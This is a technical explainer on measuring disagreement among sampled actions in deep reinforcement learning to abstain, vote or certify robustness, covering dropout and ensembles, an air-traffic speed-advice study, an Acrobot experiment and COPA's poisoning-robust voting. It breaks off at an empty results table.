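# Using the spread of a policy's recommended actions to abstain or to choose an action in deep reinforcement learning

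## How action spread is measured and turned into a decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a run, called an episode. The policy is the learned function that maps observations to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

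Many systems also learn a value estimate, Q(s,a), which is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns only these values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, trains a policy network directly, alongside a second network that estimates how good each state is.

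Training covers a limited set of situations, and when an agent is used in different ones, the difference is called distribution shift. A state unlike the training states is out of distribution, but the network still outputs an action for it. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained DQN agents on small grids with one goal cell and one lava cell, then placed them on grids they had never seen. Agents that had mastered their training grids still walked into the lava on some of the new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids.

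The set of familiar states can be smaller than the set visited during training. PPO updates its networks only on data from the current policy, so as the policy changes, the networks lose what they learned about early states that it no longer visits. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts only a narrow band of states around the final policy's paths as familiar.

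Action spread is how much several recommended actions for the same state differ. A selection rule uses these samples to decide whether to execute one of the recommended actions or abstain and use a fallback, which may be a fixed safe action, a conventional controller or a human expert. This is useful if the recommendations differ more where the policy lacks experience. They sometimes do, but samples can also agree on a wrong action, and then the spread is small when a warning is most needed.

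### Four ways to obtain several recommendations

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training experience and which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the task itself and which more data would not reduce. For example, a driver who has never seen snow has epistemic uncertainty, while a driver looking through a dirty windscreen has aleatoric uncertainty. Methods of sampling a policy differ in which kind they can detect.

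Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network T times, with a new random selection of units each time, and computes the mean and variance of the outputs. They showed that this approximates a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The spread of the outputs then roughly reflects epistemic uncertainty, which here means how much the training data leave the weights undetermined. They wanted this measure because an ordinary network's output probability can be close to 1 even for inputs far from its training data.

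Monte Carlo dropout is attractive because it requires only one network, trained once. Its weak point is the dropout rate, the probability that each unit is switched off. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes dropout estimates as less well calibrated than those of ensembles, largely because they depend so heavily on this rate. At a rate of zero, every pass gives the same output for any given state, so the measured spread always depends partly on the chosen rate.

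An ensemble is several networks trained for the same task from different starting weights or data. The members should agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere they can differ, but they won't necessarily do so. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful estimates for extreme input states. Networks with the same architecture and similar training may well make the same errors when they extrapolate. Training an ensemble also multiplies the computation by the number of members, which is one reason Bykovets and colleagues favour an intermediate method, Masksembles, which applies a small fixed set of partly overlapping masks to one network.

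A third approach adds noise to the network's input without changing the network. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) combines this approach with dropout to give speed advice to aircraft. It adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to state values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The spread of the resulting actions shows whether a sensor error of about that size would change the action. This is informative about noisy observations and about states near the border between two actions. It may not reveal missing experience, because a network can be insensitive to its input far from the training data and give the same bad answer for every noisy copy.

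Finally, one can draw actions repeatedly from a policy that outputs probabilities. This method needs the least computation but is the least informative. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) states that the entropy of a single fixed model captures only aleatoric uncertainty. For a policy, even that overstates what entropy measures. Bykovets and colleagues point out that there need not be a single correct action, so flat probabilities may just mean that two actions are equally good. PPO training also often includes a bonus for randomness, whose size affects how flat the probabilities are. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the spread of draws from a standard PPO policy is no use as a warning. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the variance of such a policy does not depend on the observation, so the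 draws scatter equally in every state.

### Measures of spread

Suppose the T samples each name one of a few discrete actions. Write n(a) for the number of samples that recommend action a, and n₁ and n₂ for the largest and second-largest counts. Three measures are common:

variation ratio = 1 − n₁/T

vote margin = (n₁ − n₂)/T

vote entropy = −Σₐ (n(a)/T) ln(n(a)/T)

The variation ratio is the share of votes that go to actions other than the most common one. The margin is the most common action's lead over the runner-up, so a small margin means strong disagreement. Entropy uses the whole distribution of votes and is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the vote is unanimous and ln K when K actions share the votes equally.

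If 10 sampled actions split 7/2/1, the variation ratio is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the margin is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. The measures can rank states differently when the 10 samples split in other ways.

| Split of 10 votes | Variation ratio | Vote margin | Vote entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0/0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
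| 7/3/0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 7/2/1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 5/5/0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 4/3/3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.09 |

A tie between two actions has lower entropy than the 7/2/1 split, even though its margin of zero makes it the most contested vote in the table. The margin is the natural choice for detecting when the policy might pick the wrong one of two candidates, and entropy is the natural choice for detecting when it has not narrowed down the actions at all.

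All of these measures are noisy when the sample is small. If each pass independently picks an action with probability 0.7, that action's share of 10 passes has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a state that gives a 7/2/1 split once can easily give 9/1/0 the next time. With 100 passes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05.

The variation ratio also has a second definition. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) uses the vote-count version above, while Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, average the output probabilities over all passes and subtract the highest average from 1. The two versions can give different values. If each of 10 passes gives "left" a probability of 0.6, all 10 vote for "left", so the count version gives 0, while the probability version gives 0.4.

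For continuous actions the usual measure is the standard deviation. With k samples of an action that has N components, one takes the standard deviation of each component across the samples and averages:

spread = (1/N) Σⱼ std(aⱼ¹, aⱼ², …, aⱼᵏ)

Bykovets and colleagues apply this formula to the mean action from each sub-network or, for discrete actions, to the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The components need a common scale, or the one with the largest units will dominate the average. A standard deviation also cannot distinguish one wide cloud of actions from two tight clusters. For example, the sub-networks may split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, where either action is sound but their average would cause a collision.

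The choice of measure can matter a good deal. Gal and colleagues used several of them to decide which handwritten digits a person should label next. A classifier reached 5% error after 295 labelled images with the variation ratio, 355 with entropy and 695 with the mean standard deviation of the probabilities, compared with 835 when images were chosen at random. This ranking may not hold for deciding when to abstain, which is a different task.

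### Separating disagreement from indecision

When every sample comes with a full set of probabilities, a finer analysis is possible. Let pₜ be the action probabilities from sample t, p̄ their average over all T samples, and H the entropy. Then, in the form that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + I

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which averages the entropy of the individual samples' action distributions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the action and the network's weights. It measures how much those distributions differ from one another and represents epistemic uncertainty.

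Two pairs of networks can have the same total entropy but different mutual information. Suppose there are two actions, and the networks in the first pair output probabilities of (1,0) and (0,1), while both networks in the second pair output (0.5,0.5). The average output is (0.5,0.5) for either pair, so the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from this total gives the mutual information. In the first pair, each network puts all its probability on one action and has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats, which reflects their disagreement over the action. In the second pair, each network has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0, because both give the two actions equal probability.

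Counting sampled actions does not distinguish networks that contradict each other from networks that are each undecided. If each network draws an action at random from its own probabilities, two networks at (0.5, 0.5) will split their votes half the time, even though their probabilities are identical.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained PPO policies to cross FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice. In each state they run 100 dropout passes at a rate of 0.2, compute the mutual information and the expected entropy, and consult a language model if the sum of the two exceeds a threshold. That sum is the total entropy, so their rule treats the two pairs above identically. They chose this deliberately because they think unfamiliar and ambiguous states both justify outside advice. As a result, the rule will also trigger a consultation in familiar states where two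 routes are equally good.

### Two selection rules

The simplest way to use a spread score u(s) is to compare it with a threshold τ. The agent executes the policy's action if u(s) ≤ τ, and otherwise abstains and uses the fallback.

A common way to set the threshold τ is to run the trained policy in its training environment, record the score in every state it visits, and use a percentile of those scores, say the 95th. The policy will then abstain in about 5% of familiar states. This method is convenient because it needs no examples of unfamiliar states, but without them it doesn't guarantee how often the rule will detect one. Coarse scores cause another problem. With 10 votes, the variation ratio can take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the vote is unanimous in more than 95% of training states, the 95th percentile is 0, and a single dissenting vote triggers the fallback.

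Monteiro and colleagues instead searched for the best τ between 0.10 and 1.20 in 22 separate optimisation runs. With fallback language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the best thresholds were above 0.9, high enough to suppress most of the models' unreliable advice. With the largest model, of 72 billion parameters, they were below 0.55. A threshold fitted to one fallback evidently should not be carried over to another. On new layouts of the same size as the training maps, combining the policy with a language model did not improve on the policy alone, and on 8×8 maps the 3-billion-parameter model lowered the average reward from 0.79 to 0.71. The combination did better in transfer tasks, with a reward of 0.95.

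Under the other rule, majority vote, the agent executes the action that the most samples recommend and never abstains. Voting helps to the extent that the samples make different mistakes. Suppose there are two actions and five samples, each right 80% of the time. The majority is right about 94% of the time if the samples' errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single sample, if all five err in the same states.

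Voting also ignores strength of preference. Suppose three value networks rate action A at 1.0, 1.0 and −10, and all rate action B at 0.9. A wins the vote two to one, but its average value is −2.7, compared with 0.9 for B. If the −10 represents a crash, averaging is surely the better method. Kenton and colleagues found that averaging the Q-values of nine independently trained DQNs reduced the share of runs that ended in lava in their grid environments. They show one state in which a single network's Q-values favored stepping into the lava but the averaged values did not. Bykovets and colleagues tested combined sub-networks with PPO. Voting did slightly better than averaging the action probabilities in preliminary trials, but overall they could not conclude that combining sub-networks earned more reward than using one of them at random.

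A designer can combine the rules, for example by executing the majority action when its margin is wide and abstaining when the margin is narrow.

### What the threshold should be, for a single decision

If the score were an actual probability of error, the best threshold would depend only on the penalties for each outcome. Suppose the policy's action is wrong with probability p, and the penalty is 10 for a wrong action, 0 for a right one, and always 1 for the fallback. Acting then has an expected penalty of 10p, which is lower than the fallback's when p < 0.1. In general, acting is better only when p is smaller than the fallback's penalty divided by the penalty for a wrong action. This rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

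Fallbacks make mistakes too. If this one is wrong with probability q, and its mistakes also cost 10, then its expected cost including the fee of 1 is 10q + 1, and the policy should act when p < q + 0.1. With a fallback that errs 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.15. "Learning to defer", which Lin and colleagues review, is based on this idea. The policy hands over where the expert is expected to do better by more than the cost of asking, which is not always where the policy is least certain. This would also explain why Monteiro and colleagues needed such high thresholds for their weaker language models.

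Action spread can be read as a probability of error only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of all decisions with a score of 0.3 are wrong. In the 7/2/1 example, a calibrated variation ratio of 0.3 would give an expected loss of 3 and a clear case for abstaining. Neither dropout nor an ensemble guarantees calibration, least of all in states unlike those where it was checked.

### Why sequences of decisions are harder

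The cost rule assumes that each decision stands alone. In reinforcement learning, however, both the policy's action and the fallback determine which states come next, so the decision should compare the total expected reward from acting now with the total expected reward from handing over now. Lin and colleagues call the gain from handing over the intervention advantage. They note that two situations can carry the same risk of failure but have completely different intervention advantages, because one is still recoverable and the other is not.

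After working with grids, Kenton and colleagues tested a majority vote of five PPO agents in CoinRun, a platform game, and found that it did no better than one agent. They suspect that the delay between a fatal action and its result explains this, though they did not isolate its effect. In the grids, the fatal step comes immediately before the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and no action can save it once it is in the air. A spread score that rises in mid-air is accurate, but it rises too late for the agent to avoid the lava.

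The fallback can also lead to more abstentions. If it steers the agent away from the policy's usual paths, the policy resumes control in states its training covered poorly, where more abstentions are likely. If the fallback is to wait and nothing else in the environment moves, the state stays the same, the score barely changes, and the agent may wait forever.

One cannot obtain the risk of an episode by multiplying the confidence for each step, even when each of those confidences is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2. The product suggests a 1/4 chance that both succeed. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss and succeed on heads, the true chance is 1/2, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0.

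### Two yardsticks

One way to judge a score is by how well it separates unfamiliar states from familiar ones. A rule that flags states scoring above a threshold has a true positive rate, the share of unfamiliar states it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of familiar states it flags. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to be lower in unfamiliar states.

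Bykovets and colleagues created unfamiliar states by changing the physics of four simulated walking and swimming tasks, and by taking screens from advanced levels of four Atari games that their agents had never reached. Disagreement between dropout passes had an AUC of 0.91 on the Atari game Seaquest but 0.37 on HalfCheetah, a running task, where the passes agreed more under the changed physics than under the normal physics. The AUC for Masksembles ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The entropy of the averaged action probabilities was no better than guessing on the Atari games, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53. Monteiro and colleagues compare this same entropy with their threshold, so the Atari result is a reason to doubt their rule outside FrozenLake, which is a far simpler environment.

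How well ensembles perform depends heavily on the task and the algorithm. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) measured an AUC of 0.993 for an ensemble of DQNs on a pole-balancing task with a pole four times the usual length. On a pendulum task, with a different learning algorithm, the ensemble's best AUC was 0.619. Both figures are the best over many altered versions of the task, so typical performance was lower. Bykovets and colleagues found that ensembles trained with PPO hardly learned their tasks. They suspect this is because the members were all trained on shared data, while PPO is designed to train each policy on its own data.

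AUC measures how well a score detects unfamiliar states, not how well it detects errors. An unfamiliar state still counts as one to flag when the policy acts correctly in it, and a familiar state does not count even when the policy errs. AUC also does not account for how rare unfamiliar states are. If 1 state in 100 is unfamiliar, and a rule flags 90% of those but also 5% of the familiar ones, then only about 15% of the flagged states are unfamiliar.

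The other measure is performance at a given rate of abstention. For single decisions, one sorts the cases by score, abstains on the most uncertain share and measures the error rate on the rest. Suppose a policy errs in 10 of 100 decisions. If it abstains on the 20 with the highest scores and 8 of the errors are among them, the error rate on the remaining 80 falls from 10% to 2.5%. Abstaining on 20 at random would leave the rate at about 10%, so the improvement comes from the score. For sequences of decisions, one has to run whole episodes with the fallback in place and compare reward or crashes between rules that use the fallback equally often.

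Results need to include how often the system uses its fallback, because a good fallback can make almost any rule look good. Monteiro and colleagues report an average reward of 0.89 on 7×7 maps for their largest language model at a threshold of 0.12, but at that threshold the system consulted the language model at nearly every step. The policy's own reward also matters. With dropout switched on, Bykovets and colleagues' agents earned 657 points on a two-legged walking task, compared with 2,959 for the ordinary network.

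## Air traffic control: voting across dropout samples and perturbed inputs

A majority vote needs no threshold or fallback, so an engineer can add the vote to a trained policy without retraining it. Guo and colleagues did this for a policy that gives speed advice to aircraft. They call the addition DODA, for dropout and data augmentation (making altered copies of the policy's input). They tested these methods under distribution shift by running the policy in airspace it had not been trained on.

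### The task

The simulated airspace is an en route sector, which airliners cross between leaving one airport and approaching the next. Aircraft follow fixed routes that intersect, and two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 3 nautical miles of each other. Aircraft cannot stop to let others pass, so they must adjust their speeds well before they reach an intersection.

Each aircraft runs a copy of the same network. Every 12 seconds, when a new radar position is available, the aircraft slows down, holds its speed or accelerates. The network takes as input the aircraft's position, speed, acceleration, heading and distance to the sector exit, and the positions and movements of the other aircraft. In training, an aircraft receives a reward of −1 if another comes within 3 nautical miles, a smaller penalty if the nearest one is between 3 and 10 nautical miles away, and another small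 penalty for changing speed. Its run ends when it comes into conflict or leaves the sector.

Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) had developed the underlying policy in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* and tested it with 30 aircraft per run. When they trained and tested it on the same airspace, an average of 29.99 to 30 aircraft got through. When aircraft chose their actions at random, the average was 17.77 in airspace A and 10.36 in airspace B.

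### From 25 network passes to one action

At each decision, DODA goes through four steps:

1. It makes five noisy copies of the aircraft's scaled state, with noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.
2. It runs the network five times on each copy with dropout switched on, at a rate of 0.2 in two hidden layers. Each pass recommends one action.
3. It treats the five recommendations for each copy as a probability distribution and draws one action from it. If three passes recommend slowing down and two recommend holding speed, the copy votes for slowing down with probability 0.6.
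4. It executes the action that receives the most votes from the five copies.

The noise is fairly large. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023), a later paper on the same problem, allows aircraft speeds from 156 to 346 knots. If speeds were scaled to this range, noise of 0.1 would be an error of 19 knots.

Step 3 is odd, because it draws from the dropout passes' recommendations when it could have taken the most common one. Suppose a single pass recommends some action a with probability p. Each of the five passes then has the same probability of recommending it, and picking one of the five at random gives

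P(draw = a) = (1/5)(p + p + p + p + p) = p

This is the same probability as for a single pass, so DODA could run the network once on each noisy copy, for 5 passes instead of 25, and still choose each action as often as it does now. Without the noisy copies, the dropout part is therefore the ordinary policy with about a fifth of the units in two layers switched off at random for each decision, and it involves no vote.

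DODA never abstains. With five votes and three actions, either one action has at least three votes or two actions tie with two votes each. Ties may not be rare. If each vote independently goes to the three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, about 10% of decisions end in a tie. Guo and colleagues do not say how they break ties. Their rule treats a 5/0/0 vote and a 3/2/0 vote the same, so the action spread has no effect once the module has picked a winner. A selection rule with a fallback could have sent the close votes to a human controller or a conventional program.

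### Results in unfamiliar airspace

Guo and colleagues trained the policy on airspace A, the simplest of four layouts, and ran it on B, C and D without further training. They compared the plain policy with versions that used only the noisy copies, only dropout, or the full module. Each entry in the table is the average number of aircraft that left the sector without conflict over 50 runs. The maximum is presumably 30, as in the earlier work.

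| Airspace | Plain policy | Noisy copies only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Every version of the module beat the plain policy in every airspace. With 30 aircraft per run, the full module reduced the average number in conflict from 5.40 to 2.40 in B, from 4.31 to 0.19 in C and from 6.52 to 4.95 in D. The best result in D still left about one aircraft in eight in conflict, far too many for real traffic.

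Combining the two parts never beat the better part alone. In B the combination scored between them, and in C and D it did worse than either. One possible reason is that both the input noise and the dropped units disturb each vote, and five votes may not be enough to make up for the lower quality of each.

Guo and colleagues give no error bars, so these gaps could also be chance. Brittain and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 3 aircraft between runs when actions were random. If DODA's runs varied as much, an average over 50 runs would have a standard error of 3/√50, or 0.42, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.6. The gains of 1.57 to 4.31 over the plain policy would then be hard to explain by chance, but most of the differences between versions of the module would be too small to interpret.

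In a further test, the researchers changed how often aircraft entered the sector. They shortened the interval from the 3–6 minutes used in training to 2.6–3 minutes for dense traffic, and lengthened it to 6–10 minutes for light traffic. Each cell in the table below gives the plain policy's score, followed by the full module's.

| Airspace | Dense traffic | Training density | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
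| B | 22.60 → 26.40 | 24.60 → 27.60 | 27.40 → 27.83 |
| C | 18.80 → 29.20 | 25.69 → 29.81 | 28.00 → 30.00 |
| D | 20.87 → 24.40 | 23.48 → 25.05 | 26.17 → 26.80 |

The gains were largest in dense traffic, where the plain policy did worst. In C, the module reduced the number of aircraft in conflict from 11.20 to 0.80. In light traffic, the gains of 0.43 in B and 0.63 in D are small enough that they could be noise.

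### What produced the gain

The dropout-only version had no vote and still improved on the plain policy by 2.6 to 4.3 aircraft. Some effect other than voting must explain that improvement, and it may also explain part of the improvement from the noisy copies. The researchers did not test a version with a single noisy copy, which would have separated the effect of noise from the effect of voting.

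Randomness may help aircraft coordinate. When two aircraft with identical networks approach an intersection from nearly symmetrical positions, they may both slow down or both accelerate, and so stay on course to meet. Random variation in their choices would eventually make one act differently from the other. This explanation would fit the larger gains in dense traffic, where such meetings are more common, but nobody has tested it on DODA.

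Guo and colleagues do not specify whether the plain policy draws actions from its probabilities or always takes the most probable one. If it draws them, it already acts with some randomness, so coordination is a weaker explanation. But the vote would then have an effect that has little to do with unfamiliar airspace, because a majority of five draws is more likely than one draw to be the policy's most probable action. A designer could get the same effect with less computation by taking that action every time.

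Guo and colleagues also don't make clear whether dropout was active while the policy learned. Monte Carlo dropout assumes that it was, and they describe the method that way, but they say they added dropout to two hidden layers of the existing policy. If they switched it on only after training, the network never learned to work with a fifth of those units missing, and there is little reason to read the variation between passes as epistemic uncertainty.

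Finally, they did not report the module's performance on airspace A, so we can't know whether DODA helps mainly in unfamiliar airspace or changes the policy's behaviour in a way that would help or do harm in any airspace.

Later work has not settled these questions. Guo's dissertation (2023), *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, presents DODA as one of three frameworks and states that all three can be extended to other applications. The original paper, however, left open whether the module would help outside air traffic and proposed testing it on standard reinforcement learning tasks.

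In the 2023 safety validation paper, Guo and colleagues train some aircraft to cause conflicts with those flying the policy under test, and search for sector settings that produce many conflicts. This stress testing would be harder for DODA than tests in ordinary traffic, which can easily miss rare failures. The perfect score in C covers 1,500 flights, and if flights were independent, 1,500 conflict-free flights would still be compatible with a true conflict rate of about 1 in 500.

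### When a vote improves on a single sample

Suppose five samples choose between two actions, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of the samples are right, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7 this is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84, so voting improves on a single sample. For p = 0.4 it is 0.32, so voting is less accurate than a single sample. Both effects grow with more samples. With 25, an accuracy of 0.7 becomes 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.4 becomes 0.15. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this result for juries in 1785.

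With three actions, as in DODA, voting can help even when each sample is right less than half the time, as long as the policy's errors are scattered enough that the right action is the most likely vote. If each sample picks the right action with probability 0.4 and each of the two wrong ones with probability 0.3, a vote of five raises the accuracy to 0.45, with ties broken at random. If all the errors go to one wrong action, voting lowers the accuracy to 0.32, as it does with two actions.

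The assumption of independence holds within any one state, because DODA draws a new dropout mask for every pass and new noise for every copy. But all the votes come from the same trained weights, so each vote is likely to be wrong in a state that the policy has misjudged and right in an easy one. Errors are therefore correlated across states, and one finds the overall accuracy by applying the formula to each type of state and averaging the results.

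The table does this for four policies that each choose between two actions. For each policy, a single sample is right 70% of the time on average.

| Accuracy of one sample in different states | One sample, overall | Majority of five, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in every state | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 in half the states, 0.5 in the rest | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 70% of states, 0 in the rest | 0.70 | 0.70 |
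| 1 in half the states, 0.4 in the rest | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Voting lowers the accuracy of the last policy because it cannot improve accuracy in the states where every sample is right, and it makes errors more frequent in the others. With 25 votes, overall accuracy would fall further, to 0.58. A policy in unfamiliar airspace could plausibly behave like this, being reliable where the traffic resembles its training and wrong more often than right where it does not. Average accuracy across all states would not reveal this pattern.

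Abstaining on disagreement would help that policy, because votes with an accuracy of 0.4 are usually split. It would not help the policy that is always wrong in 30% of states. Its votes there are unanimous, so the action spread is zero and the rule executes the wrong action.

Running more dropout passes through the same weights does not make their errors less correlated. Networks trained on separate data may make errors in different states. In some designs, it is also possible to prove how many of these networks must be corrupted to change the outcome of the vote, but DODA has no such proof.

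### Combining eight policies that all fail

If voting amplifies whatever the voters get right or wrong most often, it should do little for a group of policies that all fail. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, provides a partial test with Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links and a motor at the joint between them. The arm must swing its free end above a set height. Each step subtracts one point and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a score of −500 means the arm never reached that height.

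Liu trained eight networks from different random starts. When each network took its most probable action, all eight averaged −500 over 100 test episodes. Averaging the networks' raw action scores and taking the highest-scoring action also gave −500. On CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, four of the eight networks reached the maximum score of 500 and the average for all eight was 331, while the same averaging method scored 500. We would expect both results if combining policies amplifies their common tendency, but Liu did not test a plain majority vote on either task.

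Other ways of combining the Acrobot policies gave less clear results. Liu first converted each policy into a set of rules. He divided the range of each of the six state variables into four bins, giving 4,096 cells, and counted the actions the policy took in each cell during training. He made a rule for a cell if the policy had taken the same action there at least 8 times and on at least 70% of occasions. The rule's confidence is the percentage of occasions on which the policy took that action.

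During testing, the combined policy looked up all the rules for its current cell and used the averaged networks if there were none. With the confidence method, rules from different networks conflicted at 89% of steps, so the outcome depended almost entirely on how the system resolved conflicts.

| Way of choosing the action | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the matching rules at random | −187.02 |
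| Follow the rule with the highest confidence | −443.37 |
| Follow the rule with the most training examples | −500 |
| Follow the rule with the highest average reward | −500 |
| Follow the rules only when they all agree | −500 |
| Use the averaged networks when rules conflict | −500 |
| Ignore the rules and act at random | −498.71 |

Using the averaged networks whenever the rules conflict amounts to abstaining on disagreement. This failed because the averaged networks themselves scored −500.

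Picking a rule at random did far better than any of the deterministic methods. Liu repeated the test with five other sequences of random numbers and got averages between −194 and −206, so the result did not depend on one sequence. Randomness alone can't explain the result, because fully random actions scored −498.71. The matching rules evidently contained some useful information, though Liu cautions that this comparison does not show whether that information came from the content of the rules or from something simpler, such as how often each action appeared among them.

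The poor result for confidence depended on how Liu had built the rules. During training, the networks drew actions at random from their probabilities, and the rules recorded those draws. In the test, however, the networks took their most probable actions. Confidence became a useful guide when Liu rebuilt the rules from each network's most probable action. Following the most confident rule then scored −141.77, while picking a rule at random scored −234.26. The share of steps with conflicts hardly changed, at 88%.

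The networks were also better than a score of −500 suggests. When they drew actions from their probabilities in the test as well, the best single network scored −332.14 and the averaged networks scored −229.34. An episode's score is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of single decisions, which the voting formula requires. A policy may choose well in most states and still fail every episode because the same mistake keeps the arm from building up enough swing.

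Acrobot also involved no distribution shift, since Liu tested the networks on the task they were trained for. But it does support reading the DODA results as a sign that randomness in choosing actions can help without a majority vote. In Acrobot, drawing actions at random from the averaged networks beat always taking their top choice by about 270 points. DODA's dropout-only version, using a single random draw, also beat the plain policy.

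## Guarantees from agreement: poisoned training data and one-step decisions

A majority vote can provably withstand some poisoning, or tampering with the training data, if each voter learns from its own share of that data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses such a vote in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns entirely from recorded episodes, or trajectories. The recordings often come from outside sources, so a developer may not be able to check them all.

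### Why one bad trajectory changes only one vote

COPA divides the trajectories into u separate parts. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents. For Atari games, it adds up every pixel value in the trajectory, divides the sum by u and uses the remainder as the part number. COPA then trains one policy on each part. In every state, the policies vote and COPA takes the action with the most votes, using a fixed order of the actions to break ties.

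If an attacker adds one trajectory, the formula puts it in exactly one part and leaves every other trajectory where it was. The other u − 1 policies train on the same data as before, so if training is repeatable, they come out the same and at most one voter changes. Deleting a trajectory also changes at most one voter. Replacing one counts as two changes, because it is a deletion plus an addition, which can fall in different parts.

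In the worst case, each changed voter switches from the winning action to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two votes. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the choice therefore survives up to

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

changes. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not.

If 50 voters split 30/15/5, the lead is 15, so K is 7 however ties are broken. After seven voters switch from the leading action to the runner-up, the vote is 23 to 22 and the chosen action is the same. An eighth switch makes it 22 to 23 and changes the action. The choice is therefore safe against any 7 additions or deletions, or any 3 replacements. The vote margin was only a rough warning sign in the earlier examples, but here half the margin times the number of voters is about how many additions or deletions the decision can withstand.

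Wu and colleagues prove that no better general formula exists, because for some learning algorithms K + 1 well-chosen trajectories do change the action. Real algorithms may be harder to manipulate. The argument also applies when a developer's data may already contain bad trajectories. If there are at most 7 of them and the vote is 30/15/5, removing them would not have changed the action.

The number of voters limits K. Even a unanimous vote of 50 gives K = 25 at most, however large the dataset is. Adding voters raises this limit but leaves each with less training data.

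### Voting over several time steps

An attacker may only need to change the action in a few states where the voters are split and a mistake does a lot of harm. Wu and colleagues try to protect such states by adding up votes from the last few time steps. This assumes that a good action now was usually good a moment ago.

They illustrate the idea with six voters and two actions. Over the seven latest states, action 1 received 6, 6, 5, 6, 5, 5 and 3 votes. If only the last state counts, the vote is tied 3 to 3. Action 1 wins by the tie rule, but one changed voter can overturn that result, so K = 0. Over all seven states, action 1 leads by 36 votes to 6. Changing a voter who backed action 1 every time can move 7 votes to the other action, which reduces the lead by 14. Two such changes reduce the lead from 30 to 2, and a third would reverse it, so K = 2.

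Another variant uses the window length with the largest average lead at each step, which lets an attacker manipulate the choice of window as well as the votes. In the same example, it uses eight states, where the average lead is 4.5 votes, but its K is only 1. If an attacker flips two voters that always backed the winning action, the average lead over eight states falls to 0.5. The latest state alone now favours action 2 by 5 votes to 1, so the rule switches to a window of one state and picks action 2.

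### The certified numbers

Wu and colleagues tested these rules on two Atari games, Freeway, where the player crosses a road through traffic, and Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle, and on Highway, a driving simulator where a car drives among others. The table gives results for 50 voters trained with DQN, averaged over 20 runs. In each cell, the first number is the reward without poisoning and the second is the average K over all time steps.

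| Rule | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
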